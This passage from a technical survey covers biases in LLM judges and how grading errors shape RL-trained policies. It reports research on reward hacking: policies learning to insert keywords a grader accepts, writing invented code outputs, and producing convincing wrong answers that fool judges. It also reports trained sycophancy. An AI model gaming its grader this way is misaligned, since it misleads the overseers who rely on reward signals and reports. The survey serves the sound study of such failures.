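To test whether order matters, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, swapping their positions the second time. When Mikhailov and colleagues did this, the twelve judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. They chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%. The judges varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first position both times in 45.7% of comparisons, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in only 2.2%, and GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second.

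People seem less sensitive than automated judges to the order of the answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the answer in the top position by 4.7%, while human judges leaned slightly the other way (1.8%). But the annotators in *PRIMEAPE* preferred the first answer in 58% to 64% of untied verdicts on every criterion except safety. Each pair had only one annotator, so the first answers may have been better. A judge that scores each answer in a separate prompt avoids order bias.

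The effect of length is harder to isolate, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared judges with people on the same pairs. Judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the answers were of similar length, but when one was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. *MTalk-Bench* found the same pattern, with a preference for longer answers of 17.3% among judges and 12.9% among people. Judges therefore appear to exaggerate a preference that people share. Neither comparison proves that length itself caused the preference, since the longer answers also differed in content.

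Tests for formatting bias can have a similar flaw. The first version of the test in *Judging the Judges* (2026) always put the formatted answer first, so it could not distinguish a bias toward formatting from a bias toward the first answer. A revision added 50 pairs with the formatted answer second to separate the two.

### A judge's own writing

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better or because it favours its own style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) separated these causes by replacing words in a judge's answers with synonyms. People who rated 500 examples found the original and altered versions equal in quality, but the judges' preference for their own answers fell. The same kind of change had a significantly smaller effect when judges compared answers by two other models. This suggests the judges were responding to something familiar in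 the wording.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' choices with those of people and of unrelated judges. In nine of the twelve combinations they tested, the judge favoured answers from its own family of models, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The preference was strongest for naturalness and overall quality. It did not always extend to other models in the family, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers but marked down those of GPT-4. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that its estimates of self-preference barely changed when it controlled for length. It also found one case of the opposite bias, in which Llama models were harsher on their own answers when scoring faithfulness.

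A model judging its own answers is most like a teacher marking their own pupils. Elizabeth Kahn's group of teachers avoided this by exchanging papers, but an exchange would not remove a reader's preference for a style like their own. Using a different model as the judge would not remove that preference either. When a policy is its own judge, as with DeepSeek-V4, every answer in a GRPO group comes from the same model. An equal bonus for all of them cancels out because GRPO compares answers within the group, but a bonus for the most familiar wording still affects training.

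### Confident and formal language

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), judges rated confident and hedged versions of answers to job interview questions. Both versions of each answer had identical technical content. One judge, Llama 70B, found at least a basic understanding in 7 of 11 confident answers and praised 5 for exceptional competence or deep knowledge. It did not rate any hedged answer as showing clear understanding.

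Those are small numbers, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a similar effect by making one of two competing answers more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this moved the probability that the judge would favour that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. One alternative way of prompting cut the shift to 2 points or less, and another raised it to between 8 and 14. The instructions can therefore reduce or increase this error for the same judge.

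*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people also rely too much on confidently worded answers from language models. The lively lecturers who got high ratings for thin content similarly benefited from their delivery.

How far judges go wrong also depends on the subject. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) altered the style of essays, mathematics answers and programs. Informal language lowered essay scores by up to 1.9 points out of 10, but style changes had little effect on most mathematics and programming scores. Good style is part of a good essay, so some of the penalty may have been fair. Even so, the contrast suggests that style affects scores less when a judge has a definite result to check.

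### Halo effects, severity and inconsistency

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave 12 judges 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English and analysed the judges with methods education researchers developed for human examiners. To measure halo effects, Sunkavalli predicted each essay's scores from its overall quality and the grader's severity, then checked whether the differences between the actual and predicted scores were correlated. They are correlated if, for example, a grader who gives a higher mark than predicted for grammar also tends to give a higher mark than predicted for argument.

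Judges showed less of this than trained human examiners when both marked the same English essays. The median correlation for judges was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on another, while the two human examiners had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Judges had earlier seemed to show at least as much as the examiners, but that comparison used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the people. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved because the figures depend heavily on which graders and essays are combined in the calculation.

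Asking for each score in a separate prompt roughly halved the effect for a group of cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate prompts for this reason and cites Thorndike's 1920 study of ratings. But separate prompts do not always improve agreement with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, they made almost no difference to macro-F1 when judges gave only verdicts, and lowered it by 3 points when judges also explained them. Judging a criterion alone keeps other impressions out but may also remove useful context.

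The judges differed in severity more than trained people do. On the Portuguese essays, which are scored out of 1,000, the most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's. On the English essays, the gap between judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained examiners differed by about 1%. Yet all 12 judges correlated similarly with human scores on the Portuguese essays, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation, like GRPO, ignores any constant difference in severity.

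Automated judges can also give the same answer different scores when they rate it repeatedly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate the same answers ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. The scores clustered near the top of the scale. Averaging repeated scores reduces the inconsistency, but Sunkavalli found that it did not make judges accurate, because the average keeps any systematic error.

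Reading a judge's explanations does not reliably expose its mistakes, because an explanation can be consistent with a verdict without being evidence for it. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people judges' explanations without the questions or answers and asked which verdict each explanation supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the explanation supported that verdict 87% of the time and the right one 2%. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment likewise gave sincere but mistaken reasons for their ratings.

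### Why agreement on fixed answers is not enough for training

All these tests use a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it learns. Suppose a judge's only mistake is accepting wrong answers that end with a confident summary. If such answers make up 2% of the test set, the judge is 98% accurate. If training on the judge's scores raises their share to 40% of the policy's answers, the same judge is only 60% accurate.

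A judge may also do worse simply because the model being trained gets better. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models answered questions and judged each other's answers without seeing the correct ones. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once.

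They attribute the fall to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. Strong models tend to make one mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so their solutions look right. Using a more capable judge did not always solve the problem. As judges became more capable, the average of their success rates on right and wrong answers levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems.

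Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, so self-preference may account for part of this fall. It can't explain the whole pattern, which held for nearly all the judges and all three subject areas. A more important limitation is that Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that the studies they surveyed had not directly measured how often a policy in training produces wrong answers that it can exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues come close to measuring this. With their weaker grader, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader had newly accepted.

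*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that developers should test a judge on the answering model's own mistakes when measuring how often it accepts wrong answers. A judge that easily catches artificial errors, or another model's errors, may still miss the ones this model tends to make.

An accurate grader can still train a model poorly if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart the scores are. The paper therefore also measures reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers that the policy is likely to give. If it is close to zero, the training algorithm gets almost no signal about which answers to encourage.

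Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound that grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time, however accurate the reward model is.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. A high-quality reward model supplied the true reward, so they could measure accuracy exactly. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also built a reward model that put every pair in the right order but gave the answers similar scores. The table shows three of the five mixtures and this last model.

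| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect order, similar scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model, which was specially built, raised true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Across all the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training questions had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the specially built model. Accuracy still mattered, since an average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer runs,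 the inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and true reward could start to fall.

A developer who used UltraFeedback as the benchmark to compare the models in the first and third rows would choose the one trained only on UltraFeedback, which was much worse at ranking the answers that the policy gave. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. They also used four public reward models to train several language models, and the one that worked best varied from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models will suit every policy.

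These experiments used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO does, so slow learning caused by low variance is a greater concern for methods that skip this step.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes other cases in which a grader's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it trained a policy. One grader that was far more accurate than the alternative improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, and a checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models that were more accurate. They recommend reporting false acceptance and false rejection rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

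## How a grading error becomes a habit of the model

One mistaken score has little effect on a policy that learns from thousands of scored answers. A mistake becomes a habit when it favours the same feature again and again. To see how this happens, it helps to split a judge's score into three parts:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Bias is the systematic part of the judge's error, such as a bonus for a confident opening sentence. Noise is the random part, which averages to zero.

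### How one training step changes a trait

A trait is any property of an answer that a researcher can measure, such as its length or whether it opens with a certain phrase. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, which is above 1 for answers that become more likely and below 1 for those that become less likely. Probabilities must still add up to 1, so the weights average 1 across the policy's answers. The trait's new average equals the old average of weight × trait, which gives

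change in average trait = average(weight × trait) − average(weight) × average(trait) = covariance(weight, trait)

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models. The full version has a second term for traits whose value for the same answer can change during training, such as the activity of a feature inside the network. For traits visible in the text of an answer, that term is zero.

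Suppose 40% of a model's answers begin with a confident opener and score 0.8 on average, while the rest average 0.5. The mean score is 0.62. If each answer's weight is 1 + (score − mean), answers with the opener get an average weight of 1.18 and the others 0.88. One training step raises the opener's share to 0.4 × 1.18, or 47.2%. If the scores stay the same, ten such steps raise it to 94%. Real training steps are usually much smaller, but there are many more of them.

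The opener spreads fastest when about half the answers have it. If only 1% had it, the first step would add just 0.3 percentage points, and a trait that no answer has cannot spread.

With these weights, the change in a trait splits up in the same way as the score:

change in average trait = covariance(true reward, trait) + covariance(bias, trait) + covariance(noise, trait)

The last term is zero on average. Suppose the true reward is 0.4 for answers with the opener and 0.6 for the others. True reward alone would then lower the opener's share by 4.8 points, but bias raises it by 12, which gives the net rise of 7.2 points calculated above. This single step is already reward hacking, because the average proxy reward rises from 0.62 to 0.64 while the average true reward falls from 0.52 to 0.51.

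### Habits that spread without a grading error

A trait that covaries with true reward can spread even when the grader makes no mistakes. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not target. They compare it to an experiment in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

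They tested it on sycophancy, which they defined as following a user's wrong suggestion. A small model (0.5 billion parameters) answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which the user mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and control runs had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, they gave each model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer.

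Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion, while models trained with less reliable ones were hardly affected. The example question had four options, so a guess would be right 25% of the time, and a suggestion that is right 50% of the time is twice as reliable. Following the more reliable suggestions was correlated with correctness during training, and the models kept following them when they were wrong. Flattery in a trained model therefore does not prove that its grader preferred flattery.

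The changes that the Price equation gave for each condition added up to within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion. In a second experiment, the equation also closely matched changes in 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model. But these calculations used the model's probabilities from both before and after each update, so they explain a change that has already happened and do not forecast the next one.

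Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer shows an unwanted trait. Developers can do this only for traits they have thought to measure.

### How far a habit can spread under a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, a habit stops spreading when a further increase would cost more than it earns. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires

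score − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

to be the same for every answer to a question. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. An unearned bonus therefore multiplies the odds of a trait by exp(bonus / β). Suppose 10% of answers start with a trait, the grader gives them a bonus of 1, and answers with and without it otherwise score alike. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and the final share depends on β as follows.

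| β | The bonus multiplies the odds by | Final share of answers with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |

Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so a small bias can have a large effect if β is also small. With the β of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, a bonus of just 0.1 would raise the trait from 10% to 58%. (This assumes that training maximises the score itself. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective size of the bonus.)

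Training may stop before it reaches this optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, gave a reward model a stronger preference for headers, bold text and lists, then trained policies against it with three values of β. For small changes, the formula predicts that dividing β by four will make the final increase in formatting four times as large, but the measured increase was 1.9 times as large. In these runs, a weaker penalty made the habit spread further but hardly changed how quickly it grew at first.

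### Over-optimisation

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting model. They could not ask people to grade every answer, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model as the standard and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) that gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell, which researchers call over-optimisation.

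The Price equation shows when true reward must fall. Taking true reward itself as the trait, and using the same simple weights as before, gives

change in average true reward = variance(true reward) + covariance(true reward, bias)

The variance can't be negative, so it can only raise true reward. The covariance is negative if the bias favours worse answers, and true reward falls when this negative covariance is larger in magnitude than the variance. In the example with the opener, the variance contributes +0.0096 and the covariance −0.024, which together give the fall of 0.0144. A grader can therefore be useful while a policy's answers vary widely in quality and harmful later, when most of the remaining differences in score come from bias.

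Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. They proved bounds of this form in a simplified model of answer selection. They then tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

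Under this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million would raise the attainable gain by only about 41% and double the KL divergence worth allowing. More preference data therefore lets developers train a policy further before over-optimisation sets in, but with sharply diminishing returns.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence of similar declines with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without fitting a reward model.

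### Random errors and the learning signal

Many graders only accept or reject. If such a grader makes random errors, a right answer earns an average score of 1 − the false rejection rate, and a wrong answer earns an average equal to the false acceptance rate. The difference is Youden's J:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that decides by tossing a coin has a J of 0. A grader with a J below 0 is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. The judge in Wang's arithmetic experiments started with a J of about 0.80 − 0.22 = 0.58.

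Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how random errors affect GRPO. In the simplest version, p is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Then

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

If J is positive, wrong answers become less likely. If it is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Learning is slow when p is near 0 or 1, because the policy then gives too few right answers or too few wrong ones for a useful comparison.

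To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test suites' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
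| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction at the point the model predicted, but J alone did not determine the result. At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections.

Rad and colleagues predict that training with any grader whose J is positive eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, and that a lower J only makes training slower. Their runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to confirm this. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, training settles where the push towards right answers balances the penalty's pull towards the starting model. A lower J weakens the push, so random errors both slow training and lower its final accuracy.

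Their model also suggests that a policy can develop a habit even when the grader accepts every approach that leads to a correct answer. GRPO concentrates on whichever of these approaches was most common at the start.

### The case for imperfect graders

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures in the test results for a whole group of answers. They drew new errors each time a question came up.

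With accurate tests, the trained model's average score on validation problems was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered this by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 0.02. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. With only 90 validation problems, the uncertainty is wider than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

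Reversing every result in a group changes the sign of every advantage, so the update pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. But if this happens to 20% of groups, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its original strength. Errors in individual results can change which answers in a group look better than others. When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual results instead of whole groups, even a 10% error rate lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

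Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score reached 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. They did only one run with each judge, so the comparison can't show which of the judges' errors mattered. But the decline is consistent with over-optimisation, and the experiments with randomly reversed results didn't test for errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

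### One keyword, and training collapses

Egashira and colleagues put such errors into an otherwise accurate grader. They trained models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each training run lasted 500 steps, and the grader made the same type of error throughout. The table shows accuracy on new sums after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

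| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
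| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, as Rad and colleagues' model predicts. Rejecting a common notation did even less damage, because the policies learned to avoid that notation. When the grader rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified the text as English.

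When the grader wrongly accepted answers because of a keyword, the effect depended heavily on the word. With "Certainly", the policy added the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum as before. The grader soon accepted almost every answer, which left the policy little to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the policy began writing code-like text that it couldn't run, followed by an invented output, and the final number was usually wrong.

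Youden's J does not predict this collapse. The keyword graders accepted every right answer, so their J could fall to zero but never below it. If training adjusted each answer independently, it would never favor a wrong answer over a right one, because both would score 1. But a network learns ways of answering that carry over from one question to another. Early in training, working through a sum gave the right answer only about a fifth of the time, while writing "python" always scored 1. This probably made code-like answers more common even on sums the policy could have solved.

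Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases to find out which keywords are dangerous. For each phrase, they calculated the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have under an accurate grader. A positive value means these answers are right more often than average. The table gives four examples.

| Phrase the grader always accepted | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy reached |
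|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding "reason step by" made the policy repeat its instructions instead of answering, because the phrase came from the instructions. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the sums before the phrase could spread. The phrases associated with right answers spread as right answers became more common, whether the phrases were common or rare at the start, and accuracy levelled off.

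The effect also depended on how often the grader made the "python" error. When it did so only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, and training was almost as good as with an accurate grader. A likely reason is that a wrong answer containing "python" then earned only 0.5 on average, so correct arithmetic earned more once the policy could get more than half the sums right.

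A lower error rate did not always help. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted results close to the correct one and changed it to accept errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

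Occasional use of an accurate grader repaired some of the damage. Using one at every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the loss from errors that had made accuracy level off, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct answers, so restoring accuracy doesn't necessarily remove the habit.

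### Why studies of grading errors disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that most of the disagreement comes from comparing different types of error. The most important factor is whether the policy can find and reproduce an error. They distinguish three cases.

- **Random errors** mostly slow learning. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. With a limited training budget or a KL penalty, the final loss can be larger.
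- **False acceptances that the policy can trigger** can stop learning or reverse it, as the "Certainly" and "python" runs did. The initial error rate can be low.
- **Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger** tend to cause limited or gradual harm. They can come from a wrong answer key, for example, which affects certain questions however the policy words its answers.

Plesner and colleagues found that imperfect graders were good enough, while Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang found that "noisy data is destructive". The difference is explained by the kind of error each team used. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time. Zhu and Kang built their answer key from wrong answers the model itself had produced, so the model was rewarded for the same mistake every time it saw the same question. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in scores on five mathematics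 tests grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

Errors in real test suites can mislead developers without harming the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined false acceptances in an existing test suite for Python problems. These raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The share of reward from false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps, which suggests that the policy had not learned to exploit them.

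Models also differ in how well they withstand the same errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. But random rewards, which have a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a newer test, and other model families improved little or got worse.

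Researchers disagree about why this happened. The Qwen model may have seen the test questions before, or a detail of the training algorithm may have reinforced a useful way of reasoning it already had. Either way, an improvement after training does not prove that the grader was informative. This is a particular concern because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

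### Forecasting the effects of a change to the reward model

Developers often respond to an unwanted habit by changing the reward model, but they usually learn whether the change worked only after another training run. Wang and colleagues tested whether they could predict the result in advance. They used the same covariance as the Price equation, but calculated it from the difference between the old and new scores:

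predicted change in a feature = κ × average covariance(feature, new score − old score)

They calculated the covariance across the answers to each question, then averaged over questions. The constant κ reflects how far training moves the policy. Everything else in the forecast comes from the current policy's answers and the two reward models' scores, so it can be made without a training run.

For the main test, the researchers built eight reward models that placed more or less value on headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They also built a control reward model with unchanged preferences. They trained each of six 1.7-billion-parameter policies separately with each of the nine reward models, for 200 steps per run. They fixed every forecast before the runs began.

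Two of the eight changes made answers grow until many reached the length limit, and a rule set in advance excluded those two changes. The other six gave 24 combinations of a change and a feature. In 20 of these, the forecast had the same direction for all six starting policies, and all 20 were right. With κ fitted to the results, the forecasts also explained 82% of the shifts in headers, list markers and length.

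A simpler method explained only 50%. It measured how much an answer's score fell when the researchers deleted a feature, then predicted the policy's response from the change in that value. The difference came almost entirely from length, where the simpler method explained 7% and the covariance 84%. Longer answers tended to contain more headers, so a higher reward for headers also made answers longer. A developer who looked only at the intended change to the reward model would have missed the effect on length.

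Wang and colleagues also replaced the original reward model with three better ones, as a developer might. They kept the κ values from the earlier runs, which made this a stricter test. They correctly predicted all seven consistent directions, and their forecasts explained 66% of the changes.

Forecasting the gap between proxy and true reward was harder. Two stronger reward models supplied the estimate of true reward. After 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the six artificial changes by their effect on the gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77 because the measured order had nearly reversed. A short trial run would therefore have been just as misleading. The three real upgrades kept their order.

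The policies moved furthest from their starting point when the new reward model rewarded headers less. After such a change, the covariance could grow or change sign as the policy's answers changed, so Wang and colleagues recommend recalculating it during training. Their tests all used a single small policy model and closely related reward models, and therefore do not show how long a forecast would stay reliable for a larger system.

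## Wrong answers that graders accept

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built errors into their graders, and anyone who read the answers could have seen the policy exploiting those errors. Reference-free judges have a similar but unintended weakness. A judge that grades by plausibility accepts any wrong answer that looks right enough, so many wrong answers can receive as much reward as correct ones.

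Training can move a model towards wrong answers that the grader accepts, even if the model never learns to solve the problem. If nearly all its answers to a question are wrong, training can replace self-contradictory answers, which the grader tends to reject, with tidy solutions that contain one mistake. The grader's approval rate then rises without any gain in accuracy.

### Approval without accuracy

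Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this with Qwen3 models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Wang also used. In each of two rounds, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them itself without an answer key. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question, then used direct preference optimisation to make the accepted ones more likely. A separate program checked final answers against the answer key, but Zhou did not use the results for grading or training.

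Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model got 20.9% of 1,319 test problems right and approved 71.6% of its own answers. After training, it approved 93.8% on average over three runs, and its accuracy was 20.2%.

The judge's error rates help explain this. Before training, it accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would accept about 201 right and 515 wrong, and reject 8 right and 276 wrong. If the training pairs had the same mix, about 70% of them would have ranked one wrong answer above another. A policy can learn from such a pair what makes a wrong answer look right, but not how to get the right one.

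Since the model graded itself, approval could have risen just because training made it a more lenient grader. Zhou tested this on 128 problems by having the untrained model grade the answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing. The ones it accepted were also shorter on average than before, so padding does not explain the rise.

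Judges that played no part in the training were also fooled more often. A Llama model's false acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's rose from 76% to 92%. Even requiring three judges to agree did not fix this. The original judge could solve 93% of the problems itself and rejected nearly all the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, so it did not lack the necessary mathematics.

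In a control experiment, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. When the judge gave the rewards instead, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflated approval therefore came from the judge's rewards, not from preference optimisation itself.

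When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the judge's approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. Approval did not rise in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance partly determined whether the policy learned to exploit the judge's weakness.

### How large the gap can become

The judge approves the right answers it doesn't falsely reject and the wrong answers it falsely accepts:

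approval = accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

For the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, the calculated gap is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the measured difference between 71.6% and 20.9%. The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because the false acceptance rate can't exceed 1 and false rejections only reduce the gap. The table compares this limit, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap that Zhou measured after training.

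| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Limit | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The limit on the gap between approval and accuracy, which Zhou calls falsifiable, is true by definition when calculated from current accuracy, because approval can't exceed 100%. A limit calculated from accuracy before training can fail if training makes the policy worse. In one of Wang's pairings, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept practically every answer. The gap reached about 98 percentage points, above the limit of 67 calculated from starting accuracy.

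The largest gaps occurred when Zhou turned off the models' reasoning mode and told them to return only a final answer and a brief trace of their working. This artificial restriction lowered accuracy without changing the problems, so it simulated a policy working at the edge of its ability. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason, the gap after training was only about 0.09, though this figure comes from a single run.

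Harder tasks can leave as much room for error even when the model's reasoning isn't restricted. With full reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and the gap was already 0.275 before any training. Zhou then had it write 16 programs for each problem and kept the one the judge liked best. This raised the gap to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Selecting the judge's favourite can therefore favour convincing mistakes even without training.

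### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

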